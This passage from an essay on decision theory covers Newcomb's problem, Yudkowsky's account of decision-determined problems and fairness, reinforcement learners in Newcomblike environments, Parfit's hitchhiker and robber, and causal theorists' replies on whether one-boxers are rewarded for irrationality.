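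It might seem simpler to check the records and see whether everyone who made the same choice got the same result. Yudkowsky shows why this won't do with an example about two vaccines, each of which makes people sick for a while. How long depends on their genotype:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype G_A | Sick for a week | Sick for a month |
| Genotype G_B | Sick for a week | Sick for a day |

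Nearly everyone has chosen vaccine A and been sick for a week. The few people who chose B all happened to have genotype G_A, so they were sick for a month. Judging by the records, everyone who makes the same choice gets the same outcome, and A is the better choice.

If nobody knows about the genotypes, it isn't stupid to avoid B. But if everyone knows the table and their own genotype, choosing A is foolish for a person with G_B and sensible for a person with G_A, even though both were sick for a week. The problem isn't decision-determined, because its mechanism uses the genotype, although this happened not to show in the records.

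Payoff records can also make a decision-determined problem look as if it isn't one. If the predictor fills box B with 90% probability for every one-boxer, some one-boxers will find a million dollars and others will find nothing. The problem is still decision-determined, because they all had the same chance of finding the million.

Nozick's original problem fails this test. He specified in a footnote that if the being predicts that you will randomize your choice, for example by flipping a coin, it leaves box B empty. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin flip therefore does worse than someone who takes only box B after thinking it over. Yudkowsky removes this clause by assuming that you have no coin, or that the predictor can work out how it will land. The change is easy to make, but it means he is defending one-boxing in a modified version of the 1969 problem.

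### Gloria

Yudkowsky describes an agent, Gloria, built for decision-determined problems. She lists the possible decision-types, works out the expected payoff of each, and makes the decision that belongs to the type with the highest payoff. If two types tie, she picks between them alphabetically.

If Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, the one-boxing type averages $900,000 and the two-boxing type $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. The evidential calculation gives the same figures.

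We can prove that no agent has a higher expected payoff than Gloria in problems of this class:

1. In a decision-determined problem, each decision-type d leads to a certain set of chances over outcomes, and these chances are the same for every agent of that type.
2. Gloria's utility function gives each set of chances an expected utility, EU(d).
3. Gloria knows all of these values, so she can choose a type d* for which EU(d*) is at least as high as EU(d) for every other type.
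4. Any other agent in the same problem also has some type d, so her result is worth EU(d), which is no higher than EU(d*).

The first step requires a single mapping from types to chances that holds for all agents. The third requires Gloria to know the mechanism completely. A best type must also exist, as it always does when the options are finite. "No higher" refers to expected utility by Gloria's own standards, so a lucky two-boxer can still beat her in a single game.

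The proof is short because the definition of the class already contains most of the result, and some critics object that the class is tailored to the theory. At this stage, Yudkowsky claims only that an agent like Gloria is possible and that nobody outperforms her on these problems, not that she is rational. Gloria doesn't need any odd beliefs about causes either. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and has no opinion about whether picking up box B puts money in it.

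To explain why Gloria does better than a CDT agent, Yudkowsky describes Randy, a CDT agent who must press one of two buttons. The brown button pays $1,000. The orange button pays $10,000 but cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due to reach his account on Wednesday. Randy would normally press brown. But if he knows about the deposit and for some reason leaves it out of his deliberations, he presses orange and ends up $991,000 poorer than if he had pressed brown.

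On Yudkowsky's account, CDT agents make a similar omission in Newcomb's problem. They know that their decision-type affects box B, but they don't take this into account when deciding. Gloria takes into account everything that depends on her decision-type, a property he calls *determinative symmetry*. A causal theorist will reply that Randy's press cancels the deposit, whereas taking both boxes removes nothing from box B. The comparison describes the difference between the two agents well, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that only the effects of acts should count.

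### Fairness in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. Yudkowsky had earlier listed accurate beliefs as an assumption about Gloria, not as a condition of fairness. The words "at hand" exclude games like Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon pays people for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins everywhere, since a mind reader could always pay a million dollars only to followers of EDT. They claim that FDT seems to match or beat CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses to a rival.

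A blackmail case shows a difference from the 2010 definition, which lets the mechanism use only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer can run a program that will publish a secret unless the agent sends the blackmailer $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if the agent would pay. An agent who would refuse never receives the demand, so she never faces the decision that protects her. Read strictly, the 2010 definition therefore excludes this problem.

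In the wiki article *Fair problem class* (2017), Yudkowsky describes fairness more broadly, allowing payoffs to depend on an agent's choices *and policies*, but not directly on her algorithm. Mechanical Blackmail is fair by this standard because any agent loses $1,000 if her policy is to pay and nothing if her policy is to refuse. But if the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers with probability e, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so paying becomes the better policy once e is above 0.1%.

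Gloria's proof carries over if we replace decision-types with policies. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar argument for choosing among policies rather than choosing an act after each observation. An agent who chooses policies can always adopt the policy of doing whatever would look best after each observation, so she loses nothing from the wider choice. An agent who decides only after observing can't always copy her. Once the blackmail has arrived, paying looks better than refusing, and the agent no longer considers the policy of never paying.

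Real-life problems often fall outside even the broader class. Yudkowsky discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he can tell from your face and voice that you will pay him later. Some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, and some sincerely expect to pay but won't, so the driver is responding to more than their decision-types. Gloria can't handle such a case unless the driver is an ideal predictor. Yudkowsky wanted TDT to agree with Gloria on the problems she can handle and also to cover cases like this one.

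In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a deeper difficulty with defining fairness. Suppose I have a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and I punish anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses, though agents who follow other theories might win. The game feels unfair to her, even though I treat everyone who acts the same way alike. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare Fiona's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes people for acting like that CDT agent, but they don't know how to convert games this way in general.

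With two buttons, Gloria always loses the same game if I copy her instead. If she presses left, so does the copy, which makes right the winning button. If she presses right, left wins. So she can't both know which button wins and press it. The optimality proof still holds, but only because it assumes that she knows all the payoffs and can act on that knowledge, which is impossible here. That assumption seemed harmless in Newcomb's problem, but it rules out some games that treat all agents alike.

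*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains a theorem that replaces full knowledge with a more precise condition. The theorem applies to agents and problems written as formulas in a logic of provability, where the logic can prove that agents who act alike on a problem get the same outcome. On any such problem, a version of updateless decision theory does at least as well as a given rival if its proof system is strong enough to prove what the rival will do and what outcome the rival will get. The required strength can vary with the rival and the problem, so the theorem doesn't supply a single agent that wins on every fair problem.

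### Learning when payoffs depend on the policy

Gloria starts with a description of the problem. An agent that has to learn by trial and error may settle on a different choice, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from numerical rewards. One of their examples is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. If other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, careful driving may work better. But once people learn that the cars are always careful, they start cutting them off, and careful driving no longer works as well as it did in the trial.

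The standard model of such learning is the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends on the current state and the act. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which what happens next also depends on the policy. The process has a finite set of states S, a finite set of acts A, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each act in each state. The transition function T(s, a, π) determines the next state s′, and R(s, a, s′, π) determines the reward, both possibly with some randomness.

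Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and scaled-down prizes. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes only box B. The predictor knows the policy and fills the box with probability p:

| Act | Reward if box B is full | Reward if box B is empty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more. But the expected reward of the policy as a whole is

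p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which rises from 5 for a committed two-boxer to 10 for a committed one-boxer. Both sides of the old dispute are here in a few lines of algebra. The causal theorist compares the two rows at a given p, and Gloria compares different values of p.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep estimating the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every act it ever takes is the best available, given that the agent has that policy.

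Suppose that a learner in Newcomb's problem has nearly settled on one-boxing but still sometimes takes both boxes. Its payoff estimates approach 10 for one box and 15 for both, so it switches to two-boxing. Once it settles there, the estimates are 5 for both boxes and 0 for one, so it stays. Two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it earns half of what one-boxing would.

A learner that stops experimenting only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes have the same expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so a learner can keep one-boxing if it never finds out that taking the second box as well would add 5 to its reward. In other problems, even the weaker condition rules out the best policy. Bell and colleagues give an example with two acts, where x is the probability of taking the first. The rewards are 1 − 100(x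 − ½)² for the first act and −100(x − ½)² for the second. The best policy has x = 101/200, but the first act's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, so the learner won't keep mixing them.

Some learners never settle on a policy, even though every Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable one if its rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he predicts you will be, and you survive only if you are in the other one. When Death knows your policy but not how your randomizing will turn out, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its top-rated act nearly every time can't mix evenly, so it keeps changing its policy.

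Learners that mix their actions more smoothly can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of the problem in which the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and found that such learners reliably reached that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three possible actions that almost surely prevents even these learners from settling on a policy.

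The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor seeing the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of her randomizing. Bell and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for AI systems, whose source code others may know. They note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent these versions. With 90% accuracy and the same prizes, one-boxing then averages 9 and two-boxing averages 6. A learner that tries both will come to prefer one box, so trial and error doesn't favor two-boxing in general.

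The result also depends on what the learner assigns values to. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that rate whole policies usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected value, which is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. They also note that philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. A causal theorist who thinks it does can say that the two-boxing learners chose correctly and earned only 5 because 10 was available only to agents with a different policy.

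## Is this notion of winning convoluted or rigged?

A causal theorist can accept every figure in the payoff tables and still deny that they measure rationality. She may say that Newcomb's predictor pays people to be irrational, or that one-boxers get rich because they had better options, despite choosing badly among them. She may also say that one-boxers have defined a "fair" problem as one that their own theory wins.

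### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper put the one-boxer's question as "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answered that if someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. The philosopher David Lewis defended two-boxing similarly in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" Yudkowsky illustrates their view with an offer of a million dollars to anyone who believes the sky is green. The money wouldn't make the belief true, though you might be glad to acquire it.

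That offer, like the penalty for following theory Q, depends on something other than a choice. Newcomb's predictor, however, responds only to the choice she foresees. Yudkowsky adds that philosophers already accept this distinction when they draw payoff tables, because the rows list choices, not theories.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) agrees that the predictor doesn't reward people *for* being irrational, but he reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the rewarded choice happens to be irrational. He thinks causal theorists should admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, and stop blaming the predictor for it. Without that excuse, they can still make the same argument for taking both boxes.

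### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, offered a better defense in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a rich psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. He is very good at predicting what you will do. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Irene refuses and finds she is a millionaire. Rachel accepts and has only the $1,000, so Irene asks her why she isn't rich.

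Rachel says that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. They both knew this, so she had good reason to think that the million wasn't in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether she wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits she does, but she doesn't think this shows she chose badly. As Joyce puts it, she "is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

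Yudkowsky replies that Rachel would be content to belong to the class of people who refuse the money, whatever their reasons. She doesn't want different genes or a different way of reasoning, and the only thing she needs to change about herself is her decision. The gum-chewer who wishes she lacked the CGTA gene is in a different position, because she could give up gum and still have the gene.

This reply shows that Rachel's bad luck isn't like a bad gene. But it doesn't fully answer Joyce, who is asking what Rachel should do on Monday, when the psychologist has already either made the deposit or not. If the account is empty, refusing the $1,000 leaves her with nothing. Irene would say that if Rachel were going to refuse, the psychologist would probably have foreseen it and the account wouldn't be empty. They disagree about whether a person's type is a fact she has to work around or something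 she settles by choosing. Yudkowsky has shown that nothing except Rachel's decision stood between her and the million, but not that she could have caused the million to be there by deciding differently.

### Did everyone have the same opportunities?

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops Rachel's defense with a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque box only if he judges that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind every month for no reason, while Green could not have done any better.

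In Wells's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor scans your brain for a property, E, that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with E often get a chance at $1,000,000, and people without it rarely do. Wells concludes that one-boxers are rich for the same reason as Blue. He also warns against arguing that one-boxing must be rational because it has the higher expected return. That return is the expected value EDT tells us to maximize, so the argument assumes EDT is right.

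Whether E resembles eye color depends on what E is. Suppose a friend can talk you into one-boxing five minutes before you choose, without giving you E. You would then probably find the box empty, just as Green would if he took one box in Bluecomb. The predictor would be responding to something other than your decision-type, so the game wouldn't be decision-determined. But if E is whatever in your brain makes you take one box, then saying that a two-boxer lacked E is just saying that she was going to take both boxes. The comparison with Bluecomb works well for the first kind of E, but Yudkowsky is defending one-boxing against a predictor who tracks the choice itself.

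Wells would still count E as part of the two-boxer's circumstances, because he includes everything that her present act can't causally affect. A causal theorist will find that natural, but an evidential theorist will say it builds CDT into the definition of an opportunity. Both might agree that we should compare people who differ only in their choice and in whatever it makes a difference to. They would then disagree about whether taking one box makes a difference to what is in box B, which was their original dispute. Lewis called the dispute over the "why aren't you rich?" argument a standoff, and Terry Horgan, who favored one-boxing, called it a stalemate.

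In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) tries to break the stalemate with an example from the debate about free will. In one kind of Frankfurt case, a man votes for a candidate of his own accord, but a neurosurgeon would have made him vote that way if an earlier sign, such as a blush, had shown that he was going to vote differently. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to vote differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million.

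In the voter's case, the telltale sign didn't appear, so the neurosurgeon never stepped in. If we hold that fixed, nothing would have stopped the man from changing his vote. To say that he couldn't have changed it, we have to suppose that the sign would have appeared earlier if he had been going to vote differently. By the same reasoning, if a two-boxer had been going to take one box, the predictor would have filled it. A causal theorist can avoid this conclusion by denying that the voter lacked an opportunity to vote differently. The argument therefore works only against people who think that agents in Frankfurt cases lack such an opportunity, though plenty of philosophers do.

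### Cases in which EDT loses money

If unequal opportunities make the comparison unfair, causal theorists need a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT still end up poorer. Wells offers one in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is silly, since the contents are the same either way.

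After the coin toss, a reliable predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box and then sets a light. She turns it on if the box contains the check and she predicted that you would take the box for free, and off if the box contains the invoice and she predicted that you would pay. Otherwise she tosses another coin to decide. You can look at the light before deciding whether to pay for the box, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

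If the predictor is perfect, EDT assigns these values to the two choices after you look:

| What you see | Take the box for free | Pay $3,000 for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

Suppose the light is on. If you pay for the box, the predictor foresaw it, and she would have turned the light off if the box had contained the invoice. So the box must contain the check, and you gain $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If you take the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it contains the invoice, so your expected gain is (2/3) × $6,000 − (1/3) × $4,000, or about $2,667. By similar reasoning, paying also has the higher expected value when the light is off. An EDT agent who looks at the light will therefore always pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average.

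She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. Her average result is $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. The coin gave both agents the same chance of a check, so the difference isn't due to luck.

*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* argues that Wells has not described a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. It distinguishes four problems that his example might describe and maintains that EDT does at least as well as CDT in each. Even if Wells is right, his example is not an objection to one-boxers who compare policies. Taking the box for free, whatever the light shows, averages $3,000 more than always paying for it, because neither policy affects the coin that fills the box.

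Frank Arntzenius had tried a different example in 2008. Suppose that the Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary must choose one of two bets:

| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. If she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because a winning bet pays $2 on the Red Sox and $1 on the Yankees, while a losing bet costs $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. She therefore averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 per game. Someone who always bets on the Yankees averages +$0.70.

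Arntzenius took the causal theorist to be the one who bets on the Yankees. That is right if she starts out thinking that she is equally likely to make either bet, since each announcement then leaves her 90% confident that the Yankees will win. (If she were already sure that she would bet on the Yankees, hearing that she would lose would tell her that the Red Sox were going to win, and she would want to switch.)

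Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averaged over the wrong group of bets. Among people who heard that they would win, Red Sox bettors gained $2 and Yankees bettors gained $1. Among people who heard that they would lose, Red Sox bettors lost $1 less than Yankees bettors. Yankees bettors are richer overall only because they hear that they will win before 90% of their games, while Red Sox bettors hear it before 10%. An evidential theorist compares people who know the same things when they choose, and by that comparison Mary does better.

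This sounds a lot like Rachel's defense, except that Mary hears the announcement before she bets, whereas Rachel can't see her bank balance before she decides. EDT holds fixed what the agent already knows, so an evidential theorist can sort bettors by the announcement without also sorting Newcomb's players by what is in box B. Wells agrees that Arntzenius's argument is unsound, though he calls it ingenious. Even if it were sound, it wouldn't help two-boxers much, because a causal theorist who relies on the overall averages in the betting case can hardly dismiss them in Newcomb's problem.

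### Parfit's hitchhiker

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so one-boxers have kept the problems on which CDT does best and only added others. To show that this definition of fairness is rigged, a critic has to explain why the added problems don't belong.

Yudkowsky offers an explanation on the critic's behalf. The purpose of making decisions is to choose acts with good effects. A predictor gives your decision-making an extra effect that has nothing to do with that purpose, much as a prize for believing that the sky is green gives your beliefs an effect unrelated to guiding your actions. If we judged agents by such effects, many kinds of strange agents might win.

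He answers with a story from Parfit. Your car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver around stops. You have no money with you, but you promise to reward him when you get home. You can't lie convincingly, and you never do anything that is worse for you. Paying him once you are home would be worse for you, so you won't do it. The driver can tell, and he drives away.

In Yudkowsky's version, rescuing you would cost the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. The driver cares only about money. If he thinks there is a probability r that you will pay, he expects a profit of $100r − $20, so he will rescue you if r is above 20%. If he can read you perfectly, the results are:

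| What you would do at home | Driver's profit from rescuing you | What happens to you |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $80 | You get home and pay $100 |
| Refuse | −$20 | You stay in the desert |

A CDT agent who cares only about her own welfare and won't see the driver again refuses to pay once she is home. She and the driver both foresee this in the desert. She would gladly bind herself to pay if she could.

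It would be strange to accuse this driver of rewarding irrationality, because he doesn't care how his passengers reason. He needn't even think of them as people. Yudkowsky compares them to two kinds of black box, one of which produces $100 when someone carries it out of the desert. The boxes are heavy, so the driver would like to avoid picking up the kind that doesn't produce money.

The example is a good answer to the charge that only a contrived predictor would respond to people's dispositions. Employers, lenders and friends all try to guess how we will behave later. A causal theorist can grant this and still say that paying is irrational once you are home. The example therefore supports using the problem to test decision theories, but it does not settle which answer is correct.

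Yudkowsky points out that a real driver also responds to what passengers believe, so you might do best by sincerely expecting to pay and then not paying. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post defending FDT, argued that an FDT agent would even spend $50 to believe, temporarily and falsely, that she would pay the driver $100. A sensible driver would learn to ignore such beliefs and look for other signs.

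### Why a tiny dependence might matter

Real drivers can't read people perfectly, but they may not need to. Let a be the chance that the driver rescues someone who would pay, and b the chance that he rescues someone who wouldn't. If getting home is worth V dollars to you, the expected values are

Would pay: a × (V − $100)

Would refuse: b × V

People who would pay do better when (a − b)/a is greater than $100/V, where a is a payer's chance of rescue, b is a refuser's, and V is the dollar value they place on their lives. If V is $1,000,000, the driver only has to read faces well enough to make a refuser's chance of rescue less than 99.99% of a payer's.

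Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that CDT calculates expected value incorrectly even if the way others treat us depends on our dispositions by a factor of only 0.0001. This needn't change what anyone should do. Suppose the probability of finding the million in Newcomb's problem is 0.0001 higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers. That advantage is worth 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100, which is less than the $1,000 in box A. Gloria, the agent built for decision-determined problems, would therefore take both boxes, just as a CDT agent would. She would value taking box A as well at $900, while the CDT agent would value it at $1,000.

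Even a small difference in value can change what you do if you have a continuous range of options. Suppose that choosing a number x causes you to receive 10x − x²/2, which is highest when x = 10. Now suppose that being the type to choose x also earns you 0.0001x because of how others predict you. The total is highest when x = 10.0001, but a CDT agent will still choose 10.

Yudkowsky sees no reason to set a minimum accuracy for the predictor, though some philosophers think that one-boxing is rational only if the predictor is infallible. A cutoff would make sense if considering dispositions made you do worse elsewhere, but considering them changes nothing when they have no influence. A causal theorist won't agree that her calculation is even slightly off, since she thinks that this kind of dependence shouldn't count at all. The case of an imperfect predictor is still a good answer to people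 who dismiss the whole dispute because they have never met a perfect one.

A causal theorist may also say that ordinary people predict us from our reputations, and that CDT can handle such cases. If a driver looks you up online, your past acts cause him to trust you, and paying him will cause others to trust you in future. CDT can even recommend one-boxing in a series of Newcomb's problems. It would tell you to take only box B today if doing so raised the probability of a full box tomorrow by more than 0.001, because the expected gain would exceed the $1,000 you gave up.

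But this works only if the predictor relies on your record. Suppose she is right 90% of the time in every round, whatever you did before. If you take only box B five times and then take both boxes in the sixth round, there is still a 90% chance that box B will be empty. Building a record gains you nothing, so a CDT agent takes both boxes every time.

A predictor who does look at the agent's record can also think ahead. If everyone knows that there will be exactly five rounds, a CDT agent will take both boxes in the fifth, because no later rounds depend on her choice. The predictor can foresee this and leave box B empty in that round whatever she has done before. She then has no reason to take only one box in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The argument requires only an upper limit on the number of rounds, however large.

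Reputation may explain most of the trust between people, but Yudkowsky thinks it can't explain all of it, because faces and voices reveal some of what people are thinking. His example is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny facial movements. Yudkowsky argues that a decision theory shouldn't fail when its followers meet Ekman.

### Problems that target TDT

Critics of one-boxing can also build a problem around a predictor. Suppose the predictor truthfully tells you that, before you arrived, she simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She filled box B if the simulated agent took only that box. You now choose between box B alone and both boxes, as usual.

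A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent is running the same computation and will choose as she does, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000. If box A held $900,000 instead, the TDT agent would still get $1,000,000, but the CDT agent would get $1,900,000.

In a harsher version, an agent may take one of ten boxes. The predictor simulates a TDT agent many times and puts $1,000,000 in the box that the TDT agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if several tie. A TDT agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives a 10% chance of winning. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and win every time.

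Neither game's payout depends on the theory a player follows. In the two-box game, anyone who takes both boxes after the simulated agent has taken one gets $1,001,000. This seems at first to meet the standard one-boxers set for Newcomb's problem.

A defender of TDT can object that the same choice would not have led to the same payoff for everyone. If the TDT agent had taken both boxes, she would have got only $1,000, because the simulated agent would have taken both too. The CDT agent's choice has no such connection with the simulation. The mapping from decision-types to payoffs therefore differs between agents, and the game isn't decision-determined.

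This answer is consistent but not neutral. A causal theorist will say that the simulation is over, so a TDT agent who took both boxes would have got $1,001,000 like anyone else. Whether the game counts as fair depends on what would have happened if a computation had given a different output. Since TDT and CDT evaluate that counterfactual differently, TDT's defenders are relying on their own theory to exclude a problem that counts against it.

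Their better argument is about whom the predictor examines. Newcomb's predictor examines whoever is about to play, but this one examines a TDT agent even when a CDT agent is playing. If she examined the actual player instead, the game would become Newcomb's problem, and the CDT agent would get $1,000. It seems reasonable to require a test to treat each agent according to her own choice. But this is an extra condition, and Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they didn't know how to apply it to games in general.

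The two-box game also doesn't put CDT agents at a disadvantage when the predictor simulates one of them. The simulated agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty and everyone gets $1,000. But critics can build a version of the ten-box game against any theory whose followers choose each box with some definite probability, so CDT's defenders can't use that game to show that CDT is the best theory overall.

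*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes to deal with unfair problems by giving every problem a weight and adding up each theory's weighted winnings. Schwarz's demon, who pays people for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, gives CDT agents $1,001,000 and FDT agents $1,000. We can equally well imagine a demon who pays people for being one-boxers, which reverses the payoffs. If both demons get the same weight, w, each theory earns $1,002,000 × w from the pair, so they cancel out. So do a demon who pays only CDT agents and one who pays only FDT agents. The remaining problem is Newcomb's problem itself, where FDT agents get $999,000 more than CDT agents.

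Reversing the predictor's rule does not cancel Newcomb's problem, as it does for the demons who pay people for how they would act in another game. If the predictor fills box B only when she expects you to take *both* boxes, FDT and CDT agents both take two boxes and get $1,001,000. FDT agents do well under either rule because they change their choice to suit it, while CDT agents take both boxes regardless.

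The argument still depends on weighting the demons equally, and we might have evidence that one kind of problem is more common. It also assumes that weighted winnings are the right measure. A commenter on the post offered another definition of fairness, under which Newcomb's predictor is unfair because she punishes people for choosing the most useful option, with usefulness judged by what the choice causes. Another commenter wondered why an AI system should rely on a theory whose success depends on the system having accurate beliefs about which problems it will face.

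### Making success the test

Greene thinks we should judge decision theories much as medical researchers judge drugs. He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Under standard game theory, they should choose at random, which would win half the time. In practice most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best available rule for winning such games is rational, whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms.

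Greene argues that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they vary different things when they compare payoffs. If we vary the *act* and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's *decision theory* and let the predictor respond, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get $1 million. A causal theorist can accept both results, since adopting a one-boxing theory before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box.

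He sets three conditions for a fair trial of ideally rational agents. The agents must have accurate beliefs, since we wouldn't blame a flu drug for failing to help people who only think they have the flu. They must also have unlimited ability to calculate. Finally, the rules for rewards must not refer to the theory an agent uses, because poisoning the patients who take a drug wouldn't show that the drug is useless.

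Greene doesn't design these trials to favor EDT. He thinks its success in Newcomb's problem doesn't carry over to other cases, including one in which both boxes are visible. EDT also does badly in a smoking version of the gum case, unless the tickle defense works. Changing someone's decision theory wouldn't alter her chance of having the condition that causes the cancer, so if she followed a theory that recommends not smoking, she would lose some pleasure with no benefit to her health.

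Greene's test doesn't automatically favor TDT either. He suspects that no theory does best in every suitable trial. He also excludes trials with predictions made before the agent was born, because her theory could not have influenced them. Those trials would measure the success of whatever produced the agent. But TDT is supposed to recommend one-boxing against those predictors too, so it needs a justification that doesn't rest on the causal effects of adopting a theory. Greene suggests that FDT might be a better account because it doesn't rely on causation and time, but he leaves open whether it succeeds.

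The main weakness in his case is the choice of what to vary. He finds it odd that rationality should hinder people who have accurate beliefs and plenty of time to think. A causal theorist may find it just as odd to choose an act for benefits it doesn't cause. She can also define success differently. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing but still recommend two-boxing, because they tie rational choice to guidance and actual value. An option's actual value is the value of what would result from choosing it. You don't know either option's actual value in Newcomb's problem, but you know that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

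One could reconcile CDT and FDT by saying that CDT tells you which act is best in a given situation, while FDT tells you which decision procedure is best to have in general. The essay *coherent care* rejects a similar compromise between theories that follow the original policy and theories that respond to new evidence. It argues that an agent is a collection of related decisions held together by a continuing purpose, so treating even a one-choice problem as an isolated decision misdescribes it. A causal theorist can agree that people have continuing purposes and still ask why a purpose she had last week should make her give up $1,000 today.

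## Does a good policy make each act under it rational?

A causal theorist can agree that a one-boxing procedure is the better one to have and still take both boxes. A one-boxer might try to argue her out of this as follows:

1. It is rational to adopt a decision procedure that takes only box B.
2. If it is rational to adopt a procedure, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational to take only box B when the time comes.

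Causal theorists accept the first step for anyone who can adopt the procedure before the forecast. They reject the second step, that acts inherit their rationality from the dispositions behind them. Darwall (1986) calls this the Inheritance Principle in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*. He takes it from the philosopher David Gauthier, who wrote that if a fully rational person's "dispositions to choose are rational then surely her choices are also rational."

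To test whether an act inherits its rationality from a good policy, we need cases in which a useful disposition leads to an act that is bad for the person who performs it. Everyday examples make the inheritance sound like common sense, but they don't test it, because the act is a good idea anyway. For instance, it is sensible to be someone who checks her mirrors before changing lanes, but checking them now would be sensible whatever her general policy.

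### Parfit's robber

Derek Parfit, whose hitchhiker case appears above, also described a robbery and returned to it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). A robber threatens to start killing your children unless you unlock your safe. If you give in, he may kill all of you anyway so that you can't identify him. You have a drug that will briefly make you very irrational. If you take it, he will see that threatening you is pointless and that you are in no state to call the police, so he will probably leave.

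It is rational to take the drug, but while its effects last, you beat your children because you love them and burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. Parfit says that you have rationally made yourself act irrationally.

Gauthier objected that the crazy behavior is useful, since it convinces the robber that threats won't work. Parfit changes the story so that the robber sees you swallow the drug and already knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts does no good. The Inheritance Principle still implies that burning them is rational, because the act results from a state that it was rational to get into. That is very hard to believe, so the principle can't be true of every disposition and every act.

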